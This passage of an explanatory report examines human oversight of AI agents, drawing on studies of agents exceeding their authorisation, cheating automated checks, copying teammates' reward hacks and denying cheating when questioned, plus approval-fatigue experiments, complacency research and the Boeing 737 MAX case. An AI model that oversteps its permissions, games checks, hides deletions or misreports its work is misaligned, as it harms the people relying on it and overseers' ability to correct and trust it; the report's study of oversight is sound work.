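Zhang and colleagues overstate their result when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one of them to go beyond what they authorised. The researchers built the tasks around situations in which agents had already overstepped, so the rate for routine work is presumably lower, though nobody knows by how much. However, they counted only the actions on their lists, so they would have missed any overstepping they had not foreseen. The runs were also limited to five minutes, while the sessions that went wrong for Lemkin and Yue were long.

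Agents overstepped their authority in 19.1% of the runs they completed and in about 20% of the ones they didn't. An overseer will naturally take a finished job as a sign that things went well, but completion did not indicate whether the agent had stayed within its authority. She also could not count on being consulted, because agents asked the user something before finishing in only about a third of runs. They overstepped less often in those runs (14.0%, compared with 21.6% in the rest), and roughly three quarters of the runs with an overstep contained no earlier question to the user. The difference does not prove that asking prevents overstepping, since agents may ask more often on tasks that are easier to get right.

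More than a third of the oversteps caused no direct harm to safety or privacy. Nobody has a reason to investigate a harmless overstep. If the hire firm's agent reads the payroll folder while looking for a customer's address, and then finds the address, the owner will go on believing that the agent reads only what it needs.

In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents also overstepped more often under everyday pressures (23.5% of runs) than when the task contained a malicious instruction (17.6%). A deployer who thinks hackers cause overstepping will watch for attacks and overlook everyday pressures.

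### What a written limit achieves

Written limits do help. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave Claude Code the same harmless tasks with and without a statement in the prompt of what the user had authorised. The agent went beyond the task in 0.0% of runs with the statement and 17.1% without it. On this evidence, the owner of the hire firm should write "never delete a customer".

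Weeks of obedience would not show that the agents will always follow the rule. Qu and colleagues suspect that the agents were matching the wording of the permission statement instead of working out where the boundary lay. If so, the rule protects less well against actions it doesn't mention. It also protects only while the agent still has it.

A related study, *SNARE* (2026), found that coding agents took unauthorised extra actions on 19.51% of harmless tasks, close to Zhang and colleagues' 19.2%. The similarity means little because both teams chose scenarios that tend to provoke overstepping, and different scenarios would have produced different rates.

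### Cheating, and the difference between models

An agent can also cheat while staying within its permissions, for example by satisfying an automatic check without doing the work. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security company Gray Swan, reports how often 20 models did this across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

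The choice of model can change a, the chance that an agent acts against a belief, by a factor of nearly 80. The builder's name is a poor guide to a, since Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. A small firm may not know which model its agent uses.

A low cheating rate doesn't guarantee restraint in general. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the averages for the four models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, lay between 15.4% and 23.7%, a much narrower range. The two tests measure different behaviour in different settings, so a deployer can't use one score in place of the other.

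Asking the agent afterwards is an unreliable way to find out what it did. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that five leading models all cheated when the UK's AI Security Institute tested them on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when questioned. The Institute used an AI monitor to find the cheating and regards its rates as minimums because the monitor may have missed some cases. The tasks were very different from office work, but the result is another reason not to treat an agent's answer as an audit.

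A deployer also can't assume that agents working together will catch each other cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. When an overseer sees several agents give the same answer, it may be because one cheated and the others copied it.

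### Does a better mental model improve oversight?

The test also relies on the assumption that people with accurate beliefs supervise better, and the evidence for that comes from automation other than AI agents.

The cleanest experiment is in *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019). Paid volunteers played a game in which they judged whether objects on a factory line were defective, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. They earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice, lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice, and earned nothing for checking the object themselves. Someone who always accepted would therefore expect to earn 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object, the same as someone who never accepted. Players could expect to profit only by learning when the AI was wrong, and one who always knew would make 320 cents on 100 objects.

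Players did better when the AI's errors followed a simple, consistent pattern than when the pattern was complicated or partly random. This supports the idea that accurate mental models improve performance, provided that people can learn the error pattern. The players also found out immediately whether each decision was right. An office manager who approves a wrong merge may never get that feedback, and her agent may make a different mistake next time.

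Research on drivers supports this, though it also shows that knowledge helps only so much. In a simulator study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, Gaspar, Carney and colleagues (2020) compared drivers who had a strong understanding of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, with drivers who had a weak one. Those who understood it better responded faster in unusual situations that the system could not handle.

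*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports less encouraging results. On a test track, 76 people supervised a car that drove itself very reliably until it came to an obstacle it would not avoid. Although the researchers had told them about the system's limits and their own responsibility, 21 of them hit the obstacle while looking at it. After a long stretch of good driving, they apparently expected the car to avoid it.

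Yue's mistake looks similar. She could have explained why an agent might ignore an instruction, but after weeks of good behaviour on a test inbox, she expected hers to obey. So b should measure what people rely on while the agent is working, which a questionnaire may not capture.

No study has yet tested whether overseers with accurate beliefs about AI agents catch more of the agents' failures than overseers without them. The evidence from pilots, drivers and players makes it likely that they do, but any estimate of how much accurate beliefs help an untrained person supervising an agent is an inference from those groups.

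### A ranking of the beliefs

Those gaps allow only a rough ranking of the beliefs, from most to least dangerous. The ranking assumes an agent that can alter or delete things that matter to the deployer.

1. "The agent will stay within what I asked." This covers trust in a written rule and trust that an agent won't do what nobody mentioned. It played a part in all three confirmed incidents, laboratory studies repeatedly find agents overstepping, and a deletion can take seconds. Its place near the top is fairly firm. With a read-only login it drops a long way, although an agent can still read something it shouldn't.

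2. "The agent's account tells me what it did." Plans, summaries and confessions all belong here. Agents often give wrong accounts, and a person who relies on them has given up the main way of noticing. It is firm that this belief ranks above the ones below, because it raises h for every other mistake. Whether it belongs below the belief about staying within the request is uncertain. It may well do more harm in total, through errors that nobody ever reports.

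3. "A plausible result shows that the method was sound." Cheating rates and the fruit-fly analysis show how this fails, and a plausible result by definition raises no alarm. It ranks lower because a wrong figure usually takes longer to do damage than a deletion does, which leaves time for someone to find it. The place is moderately firm for work that somebody will use later, and wrong for work that takes effect at once, such as sending payments.

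4. "A good trial predicts the full job." Yue had weeks of good results and Lemkin had several good days. Two anecdotes and some arithmetic about small samples are thin support, so this could easily change places with the belief about plausible results. Its main effect is probably indirect, by persuading people to loosen the agent's permissions.

5. "Agents that agree have checked each other." Vaid's results suggest that agents contradict this belief often when they can see each other's work. It ranks low only because a small firm is less likely to run several agents, and that is a guess. If builders make reviewer agents standard, it will move up.

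6. "The agent follows fixed rules." Newcomers often believe this and agents often contradict it, but the results tend to be visible and cheap to correct. The low place is fairly firm, with an exception for people who stop checking because the first ten results followed a pattern.

Excessive distrust is missing from the list because it mostly deprives a firm of useful work, and the test measures damage that oversight failed to prevent.

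The weakest part of the ranking is b, because there is no survey of people who supervise agents in ordinary organisations. If a survey found that nearly all of them already knew that a written rule can fail, and acted on that knowledge, the belief about the agent's own account would replace the belief about staying within the request in first place.

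## How much of the failure is inattention rather than misunderstanding?

The office manager at the hire firm may click "Yes" on her fortieth approval prompt of the afternoon without reading it, even though she knows the agent can merge a father's record with his son's. Correcting her beliefs would not help, because they are already accurate. Researchers call it complacency when people check automation less than its reliability warrants.

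On that definition, a person who rarely checks isn't necessarily complacent, because some tools, such as a pocket calculator, don't need checking. How much to check an agent is harder to judge, because it may need very little checking on routine steps and a great deal on the one step that deletes something.

### Why people stop checking

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account, based on industrial plants where computers ran the process and people watched. Experiments had shown that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens. Bainbridge concluded that people cannot reliably monitor for rare faults, so automatic alarms have to do it, but then someone must notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what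 they are.

If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and weighs them faster, even an attentive operator can't check its decisions as it makes them and can judge only whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task", and neither more attention nor a better mental model would make it possible.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested the effect of attention directly. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

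After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. But when watching for malfunctions was their only task, people noticed failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied. They evidently could recognise a failure, but missed more of them when they had other work to do. An office manager who supervises an agent between phone calls is in much the same position as the people who also had to steer.

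Expertise does not protect people from complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the research, found complacency among both novices and experts, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. It also found that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, the tendency to rely so heavily on an automated aid that one misses what it misses or follows its wrong advice. Practice with an automation's actual failures, however, is different from simple practice.

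Developers who supervise agents also report approving actions without examining them closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 of these developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a destructive command or reading a sensitive file, without looking closely. The figure for less careful reviewers was 67%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

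In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more freely, but the difference remained after adjustment for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey relies on self-reports, and hearing about an incident is not the same as understanding its cause. Still, the result suggests that warnings alone may not make overseers more careful.

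### The approval-prompt experiment

The largest direct test of people approving an agent's actions comes from Anthropic, which used the result to justify a product change. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) announced that new sessions on several plans would start in auto mode, in which a classifier, rather than the user, reviews the riskier actions.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. It calls them professional testers but gives no details of their programming experience. They worked in a specially built environment, so their own files were not at risk. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

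The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. Of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, the testers rejected only six, or about 5%, and missed the other 110. Adding these testers as a second check behind the classifier would therefore have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

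The share of dangerous commands that human testers caught also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is probably part of the reason, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who clicked fastest may have been the likeliest to reach 50 prompts. Testers early in a session still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so tiredness from the session itself cannot explain most of the failure. Testers may have arrived with a habit of clicking through prompts, cared little about files that weren't theirs, or been unable to tell what the command would do. Anthropic reports no follow-up question that would distinguish these explanations.

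Anthropic found that in real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The company takes the first figure as a sign that many users click reflexively, though it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe commands. The contrast suggests that people push back when they can read a proposal and form an opinion about it. But it doesn't measure their attention, because a plan contains more to object to than a single command, and a user may reject a sound plan just to get a better one.

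According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, joined Anthropic in telling a US government consultation that approval fatigue was a core vulnerability. Google DeepMind has warned that attackers might deliberately cause this fatigue.

### How many harmful actions get through?

The answer depends on what share of an agent's actions is harmful, which nobody knows. If that share is s and the reviewer catches a share c of the harmful actions, then 1,000 × s × (1 − c) harmful actions get through in every 1,000 actions. The table assumes that 1% of actions, or 10 in every 1,000, are harmful.

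| Reviewer | Share caught | Harmful actions that get through, per 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 10.0 |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | about 5% | 9.5 |
| All testers | 13.6% | 8.6 |
| Testers early in a session | about 17% | 8.3 |
| Classifier, on 52 real cases | 83% | 1.7 |
| Classifier, on the testers' commands | 89% | 1.1 |

If only 0.1% of actions were harmful, every figure in the last column would be a tenth as large, but the testers would still let through nearly eight times as many harmful actions as the classifier on the same commands.

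The 83% comes from Anthropic's earlier test on real oversteps. These are probably harder to spot than the commands in the experiment, because an agent that oversteps often appears to be solving the user's problem sensibly. Nobody has published a comparable human figure for real oversteps.

A reviewer also has to let harmless actions through. In the earlier test, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. Anthropic did not publish how often the testers refused harmless commands, so the experiment cannot show whether the few who said no were good at telling harmful commands from harmless ones or were just suspicious of everything.

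By the same arithmetic, a high approval rate proves little by itself. If 10 in 1,000 actions are harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of prompts, more than the 97% that real users approve. To judge how well users review prompts, one would have to know which 3% they refuse.

Asking reviewers more often might even make things worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500, and argues that the second can be less safe because routine prompts use up the attention the reviewer needs for a dangerous one. The argument is based on a mathematical model of a reviewer who tires, with no human participants, but it fits the decline Anthropic observed.

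Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. That is consistent with its experiment only if careful review differs greatly from what the testers were doing. It probably does, but a deployer can't assume that an overseer busy with other work will review carefully.

### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced Claude Code users give the agent automatic approval more often than new users, but also interrupt it more often. If people simply became complacent with time, they should interrupt less. People with fewer than 50 sessions let every action through automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. The share of turns in which users interrupted the agent also rose, from 5% among people with about ten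 sessions to around 9% among more experienced ones. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On this interpretation, good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, rather than approving every action.

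The increase can also be read less favorably to experienced users. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses that they "don't intervene much more often". The interruption rate nearly doubled, but that is only four more interruptions per 100 turns. Interruptions may also just replace refusals that users would once have made at an approval prompt. And if an agent takes more actions per turn when nobody has to approve them, people could interrupt more often per turn while intervening less often per action.

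The reasons for interrupting don't settle the question either. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). These users were clearly watching whether the work was progressing, which is different from watching for a dangerous command.

Anthropic itself offers other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The product also started everyone with manual approval at the time, so some of the change was people adjusting that setting. People who stayed for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

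The data are evidence against the idea that experienced users stop watching altogether. They don't establish whether those users catch more harmful actions, because Anthropic counted interventions but not the harmful actions users missed. Anthropic also warns that software is unusually easy to test, and that the same change may be slower or look different where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Much of the work in a small deployer's office is that hard to check.

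### Does overseeing wear people down?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes a stronger claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". It argues that reliable oversight takes attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the work, and that long use of automation weakens all three. As the agent gets better, its overseer gets less practice, so she is least prepared for the rare case in which she has to step in.

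Inattention may also create a feedback loop. Builders often use people's approvals to judge or train their systems. If a tired overseer approves a fluent, confident summary without examining it, and the builder counts this as a success, later versions may produce more summaries of that kind, which are even easier to approve without thinking.

The vigilance studies and complacency experiments provide good support for the claim about attention over an hour or an afternoon. There is less support for the claim about skills over months or years. Bainbridge argued that both manual skill and knowledge of a process fade without use, but much of the newer evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns people using AI to produce something rather than overseeing it. For example, one study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which doesn't show that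 an overseer catches fewer errors. Mitchell and colleagues call for more research on this. The feedback loop is a reasonable worry, but nobody has yet demonstrated it with agents.

Experienced pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator study did about as well as trainees on most tasks and better on a few, so years with the automation had not obviously made them worse at understanding it. But neither that study nor Anthropic's tested whether people could still do the work by hand, which is the skill most likely to fade.

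Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. That difference is real, but it shows only that adapting will be harder. They also argue that better explanations and logs won't solve the problem, because people need attention to use those too. This is more convincing, although it wouldn't apply to a display that needs less attention.

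For a small firm, the greater danger may be that nobody acquires the skills at all. Bainbridge noted that the automated plants of her time depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience. The office manager at the hire firm can spot wrongly merged records for a father and son because she has spoken to both on the phone. Her successor may know the customers only from a list the agent maintains.

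### Telling the two explanations apart

To stop a dangerous action, an overseer has to examine it properly and recognise the danger. The testers caught 13.6% of the prompts, which is what would happen if they examined 20% properly and recognised the danger in 68% of those. They would also catch 13.6% if they examined 68% properly and recognised the danger in 20% of those. Perfect understanding would raise the catch rate to 20% in the first case and 68% in the second, so the same result could justify very different remedies.

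Other studies show that people can miss problems even when they are paying attention. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected the agent's output, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a great deal.

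In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions. Eighteen decisions are too few to cause much fatigue. But some participants may have understood an action and been happy for the agent to take it, so not every approval was necessarily a mistake.

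*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. The user's review of the agent's actions, or lack of it, contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the files. These figures appear to favour the inattention account, but people turn on automatic approval deliberately, often because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session. Prompts they can't interpret give them another reason.

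Misunderstanding and inattention make each other worse. An office manager who can't tell what a command does gains nothing by reading it, so she stops reading and misses the prompts she could have understood. An owner who thinks a written rule makes deletion impossible has no reason to look for deletions. This looks like carelessness from outside, but the owner is acting sensibly on a false belief, and won't find out that it is false without looking.

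Researchers could separate inattention from misunderstanding by showing overseers the dangerous commands they had approved, mixed with harmless ones, and asking what each command would do, with no time limit. Overseers who now recognise the danger probably weren't paying attention before, while those who still miss it don't understand the command. Giving some overseers a break after 40 prompts would also help separate the two causes, because rest can restore attention but can't teach anyone what a command means.

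Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking the time people spend on each review and planting known errors to see whether they catch them. Review time alone is ambiguous because people may have learned to read the prompts faster, but planted errors would show whether they still catch what matters. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that both methods amount to workplace surveillance, and a manager could misuse the results to judge staff.

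Some failures won't fit neatly under either inattention or misunderstanding. An overseer could read a deletion prompt, understand it, and approve it because the agent has always been right before, like the test-track drivers who knew their car's limits but still expected it to avoid the obstacle.

The hire firm could run a small version of this test on a copy of its customer list. The owner could plant ten wrong merges among 100 proposals, five in each half, and ask the office manager to review them on an ordinary working day. If she catches four in the first half and one in the second, then finds the rest the next morning, she mostly needs fewer prompts and interruptions. If the next morning she still thinks two customers with blank addresses are the same person, she needs to learn more about how the agent matches records.

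## Does better documentation correct the mistakes?

If the office manager at the hire firm doesn't know how the agent matches records, the simplest remedy is for the builder to explain it in writing. The builder could warn her that the agent may treat two blank addresses as a match, so that she can look out for merges of that kind. This helps only if somebody writes the explanation, and she reads it and remembers it when she needs it. The Boeing 737 MAX is a well-known case of a builder leaving out such an explanation.

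### The function missing from the manual

The MAX, which entered service in 2017, had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push the nose back down. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how it worked. MCAS operated only when pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If a sensor reported that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still reported too steep an angle, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

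The aircraft had two of these sensors, and MCAS relied on one at a time. On Lion Air flight 610, on 29 October 2018, one sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the other. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A similar fault set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, and 157 people died.

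Boeing's manual for MAX pilots did not describe MCAS. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traces the omission to 30 March 2016. A few hours after Boeing approved a redesign that let MCAS operate at lower speeds, its chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the manual. He wrote that it was "completely transparent to the flight crew" and worked only far outside normal flight. The FAA agreed. The investigators could not establish whether Forkner knew about the redesign, so he may have been unknowingly describing the earlier version.

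Boeing also had a financial motive. Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification* recounts that Boeing tried to persuade regulators not to require simulator training, and the aviation site AirInsight points to a 2011 contract that would have required Boeing to give Southwest Airlines a discount if the MAX needed such training. Two slides of a 75-page Boeing presentation described MCAS to Southwest in 2014, but the information never reached its pilots, which shows that a deployer can have a document that the people overseeing the system have never seen.

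Boeing assumed that pilots could manage without the explanation because, if MCAS acted wrongly, they would recognise a runaway stabiliser, a fault they already knew, and respond within about four seconds. But in 2012 one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and rated the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's simulator tests also moved the stabiliser without the alarms that a faulty sensor would set off, such as a shaking control column and warnings about speed and altitude. The NTSB examined the two accident flights and an earlier Lion Air flight that had the same fault but landed safely. The three crews responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed.

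The House Committee blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions, its lack of openness and the FAA's weak supervision. A paragraph in the manual might not have saved both aircraft, since pilots were due to have received one by the second crash. After the Lion Air accident, regulators ordered airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions but did not require formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. When Ethiopian investigators reported that crews lacked documentation on MCAS, the NTSB called the finding misleading because Boeing had sent the information to every operator four months before the crash.

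The Ethiopian crew discussed the right switches, and the flight data suggest that they used them to cut off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser. But the aircraft was already so far out of balance that they had to keep pulling on the controls. About half a minute before impact the motor was working again, probably because the crew had switched it back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time. The NTSB maintained that correct use of the procedures would have saved the aircraft. Even if that is true, the instructions had reached the airline and did not prevent the crash. Boeing later changed the software, and in January 2020 it agreed to back simulator training.

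### What a deployer can read

Before connecting an agent, the owner of the hire firm could read its marketing, its product guide and perhaps a system card, which is a builder's report on how a model or product behaved in safety tests.

Marketing can create mistaken beliefs that the other documents then have to correct. Perplexity, for example, argued that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when defending agents that ignore websites' rules for automated visitors. A newcomer who took the comparison literally would expect an agent to have a colleague's common sense.

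Product guides are usually more accurate, and some are very detailed. But they are organised by feature, so a reader has to know that a feature matters before looking it up. Replit's guide covered the rollback that Jason Lemkin needed, but he asked the agent instead.

System cards contain the most careful testing, but few deployers will find one for their product. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched public documents on 30 widely used agents for 45 pieces of information about each. Eight of these concerned safety, evaluation and social impact, which makes 240 entries across the 30 agents. The researchers found no information for 135 of them (56%).

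| Public information at the end of 2025 | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Scores on tests of capability | 9 |
| Results of the builder's own safety tests | 5 |
| A system card for the agent, beyond the one for its model | 4 |
| Documented testing by an outside party | 3 |

The gaps were largest for the kinds of agents an untrained deployer is likely to shop for. Safety entries were blank 66% of the time for business workflow agents, such as those that update customer records, compared with 44% for chat products. Claude Code, used mainly by programmers, was the only agent with information in all eight safety entries.

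A blank entry doesn't prove that a builder ran no tests, since the builder may keep the results private or share them with large customers under contract. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entries, and only four companies offered substantive comments. The figures are also almost a year old. An earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found ample information about what agents could do and little about safety. It covered a different selection of agents, so the two editions can't show whether disclosure is improving.

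### A model under test and an agent at work

Even a good system card describes a model with the tools and instructions its testers chose. The hire firm runs that model with the owner's login, a connection to its accounts program and four words of instruction. Suppose a card reports that a model deleted files without permission in one test run out of 1,000. The owner cannot use that rate to predict how likely the model is to delete records from the customer list, because the test files may have been easy to recognise as important, while a customer record with no address looks safe to delete. The owner's software may also differ from the testers', and in Zhang and colleagues' study the rate of overstepping varied widely between combinations of model, settings and software.

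Staufer and colleagues therefore warn that documents about the model alone can falsely reassure buyers. They give the example of Breeze, the agents in HubSpot's customer-management software. Breeze selects an OpenAI model automatically, so a customer may not know which system card applies. HubSpot had an outside firm test the product's security but published neither the method nor the results. It also holds certificates for data protection and security, which are useful but don't cover whether an agent will merge a father's record with his son's. HubSpot can't foresee how each customer will use Breeze, and the customer can't inspect the model, so neither can fully document the risks alone.

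### Do people act on limits they have read about?

The most relevant experiment is a 2013 study of adaptive cruise control by Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems. Its 51 drivers each read one of three descriptions of the system. One covered all the system's possible failures, another left failures out, and a third added failures that never occurred in the experiment. Everyone then drove the same 56 kilometres of simulated motorway three times within six weeks.

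The descriptions influenced drivers' initial beliefs, but limits they had read about and never encountered faded from their mental models. This is useful when the limit was invented, but a driver who hasn't yet encountered a rare, real limit can't tell it from an invented one. The office manager may read that blank addresses cause wrong merges, see 200 correct merges and stop thinking about the warning, much as Javaux's pilots forgot the rules they seldom used. An explanatory video would have the same problem.

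Leaving the limits out also caused problems. The thesis *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes* reports that an idealised description raised drivers' trust only temporarily, and that trust then declined steadily as they ran into limits the description had left out. Wrong and incomplete mental models became more realistic with experience, but the thesis concludes that trial and error without information is not enough for stable trust. Builders therefore have a commercial reason to disclose limits, but only those that customers will notice.

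These findings are about beliefs and trust, not whether people catch failures. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) studied responses to failure more directly, with 26 drivers, including experienced users. Users' mental models affected how they reacted when the system failed, but their trust in it did not. So correcting beliefs is worthwhile if a document can do it. However, the drivers who hit the obstacle in Victor and colleagues' study had been told about the car's limits.

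Research on documents for agents has hardly reached this stage. *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents* (Gu, 2026) proposes replacing general claims about a model with a profile of its results on each type of task. Gu sorted prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, into 30 types. A model's profile is the share of comparisons it won on each type. A high share of ties is treated as a warning to ask a question or bring in a second model.

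Profiles by task type could help a deployer who wants to know whether an agent is good at a particular job, but win rates are a less suitable measure. A model that wins 70% of comparisons isn't necessarily right 70% of the time, since both answers may be wrong, and a tie can mean that both were excellent. The prompts were also single questions, so they didn't test actions such as deleting records. Gu showed that task types help predict which model people prefer, but did not show the profiles to anyone who had to decide whether to delegate.

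General warnings look less promising because, in Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who had heard of problems with agents tended to review actions less closely. No published experiment appears to have compared the permissions chosen or the errors caught by deployers who were given different documents about the same agent.

### Is it worth writing?

Documentation is cheap for the builder to produce and reaches every customer at once. Outsiders can also audit it. Staufer and colleagues could count what builders had left out of theirs, and the House investigators could date the removal of MCAS from the manual almost to the hour because Boeing had to request it in writing. Written limits also help settle who is responsible after a failure. The EU's AI Act requires builders of high-risk systems to supply instructions.

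Documentation that settles who is responsible does not always benefit the deployer. Staufer and colleagues found that platforms for building agents, such as those from Zapier and Salesforce, generally offer safeguards as optional extras. A line in the guide telling customers to review all changes may protect the builder in a dispute without helping the office manager review them.

Documentation can also be wrong. Boeing certified the MAX with an alert for disagreement between the two angle sensors, but the alert was inoperative on more than 80% of the aircraft. Boeing identified the cause in August 2017, told its software supplier and kept delivering aircraft. If this can happen under a regulator that approves manuals, a guide that may cover 20 versions of an agent's software will contain errors too.

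Many people won't read the documentation. We don't know how many deployers do, but drivers are often unaware of limits that car makers routinely list in the owner's manual. Suppose 1,000 small firms receive a guide, 300 owners read it, and half of those follow its advice to create a login that cannot delete. That protects 150 firms without anyone having to remember anything afterwards. If the guide instead asks staff to check merges for blank addresses, and only half of the 150 firms still do so when such a merge appears, it protects 75. A builder that made the restricted login the default would protect nearly all 1,000. These numbers are invented, but the three options would rank the same way with most plausible ones.

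A useful page for unskilled deployers would therefore focus on the decisions they make once, at setup. The table gives wording that might suit the hire firm.

| Content | Example | Support |
|---|---|---|
| What the login allows | "Your own login lets the agent delete customers. Create one that can't." | Strong: reported incidents and plain logic |
| Which limits hold | "The agent usually follows a written rule. The database enforces a permission." | Strong: incidents and laboratory tests of agents |
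| How to stop and undo | "Stop it here. Restore from the backup, whatever the agent tells you." | Moderate: a few incidents |
| Where to check | "Open ten merged records. Don't rely on the summary." | Moderate: tests in which agents misreported their work |
| What ends the prompts | "'Don't ask again' covers every later deletion." | Inferred from research on pilots |
| A mistake to try | "Ask it to merge these two test customers with blank addresses." | Inferred from the driving experiment |
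| Version and test conditions | "Tested on 3 November, version 4.2, with a customer database." | Reasoning only |

The builder would have to write most of this page, but only the firm can fill in which login it used and where its backup is. The ratings apply to the evidence that each point matters. No one has tested whether an owner who read the page would act on any of the rows. The advice on the login is the most likely to be followed, because it takes ten minutes and the owner only has to do it once.

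## Can the interface show what the agent is doing and may do?

A setup page can help the owner of the hire firm choose a login, but the office manager, who oversees the agent while it works, depends on what her screen shows. Research on cockpits suggests that the screen should show the current mode, announce any change the operator did not command, and show what the automation will do next.

A mode display can be accurate but useless, as "HOLD" was in the Asiana cockpit. For an agent, a label such as "Deletes files without asking" would help a newcomer more than "Free" or "Auto", because she would not have to remember what the label meant.

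### Announcing a change

Sarter and Woods suggested signalling mode changes by sound or touch. In 1999, Sarter and her former student Aaron Sklar published a test of touch signals. Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000) describes how 21 flight instructors flew a simulator in which the automation sometimes changed its status by itself. A third of them had only the usual visual signs, a third felt a vibration on the wrist, and a third had both.

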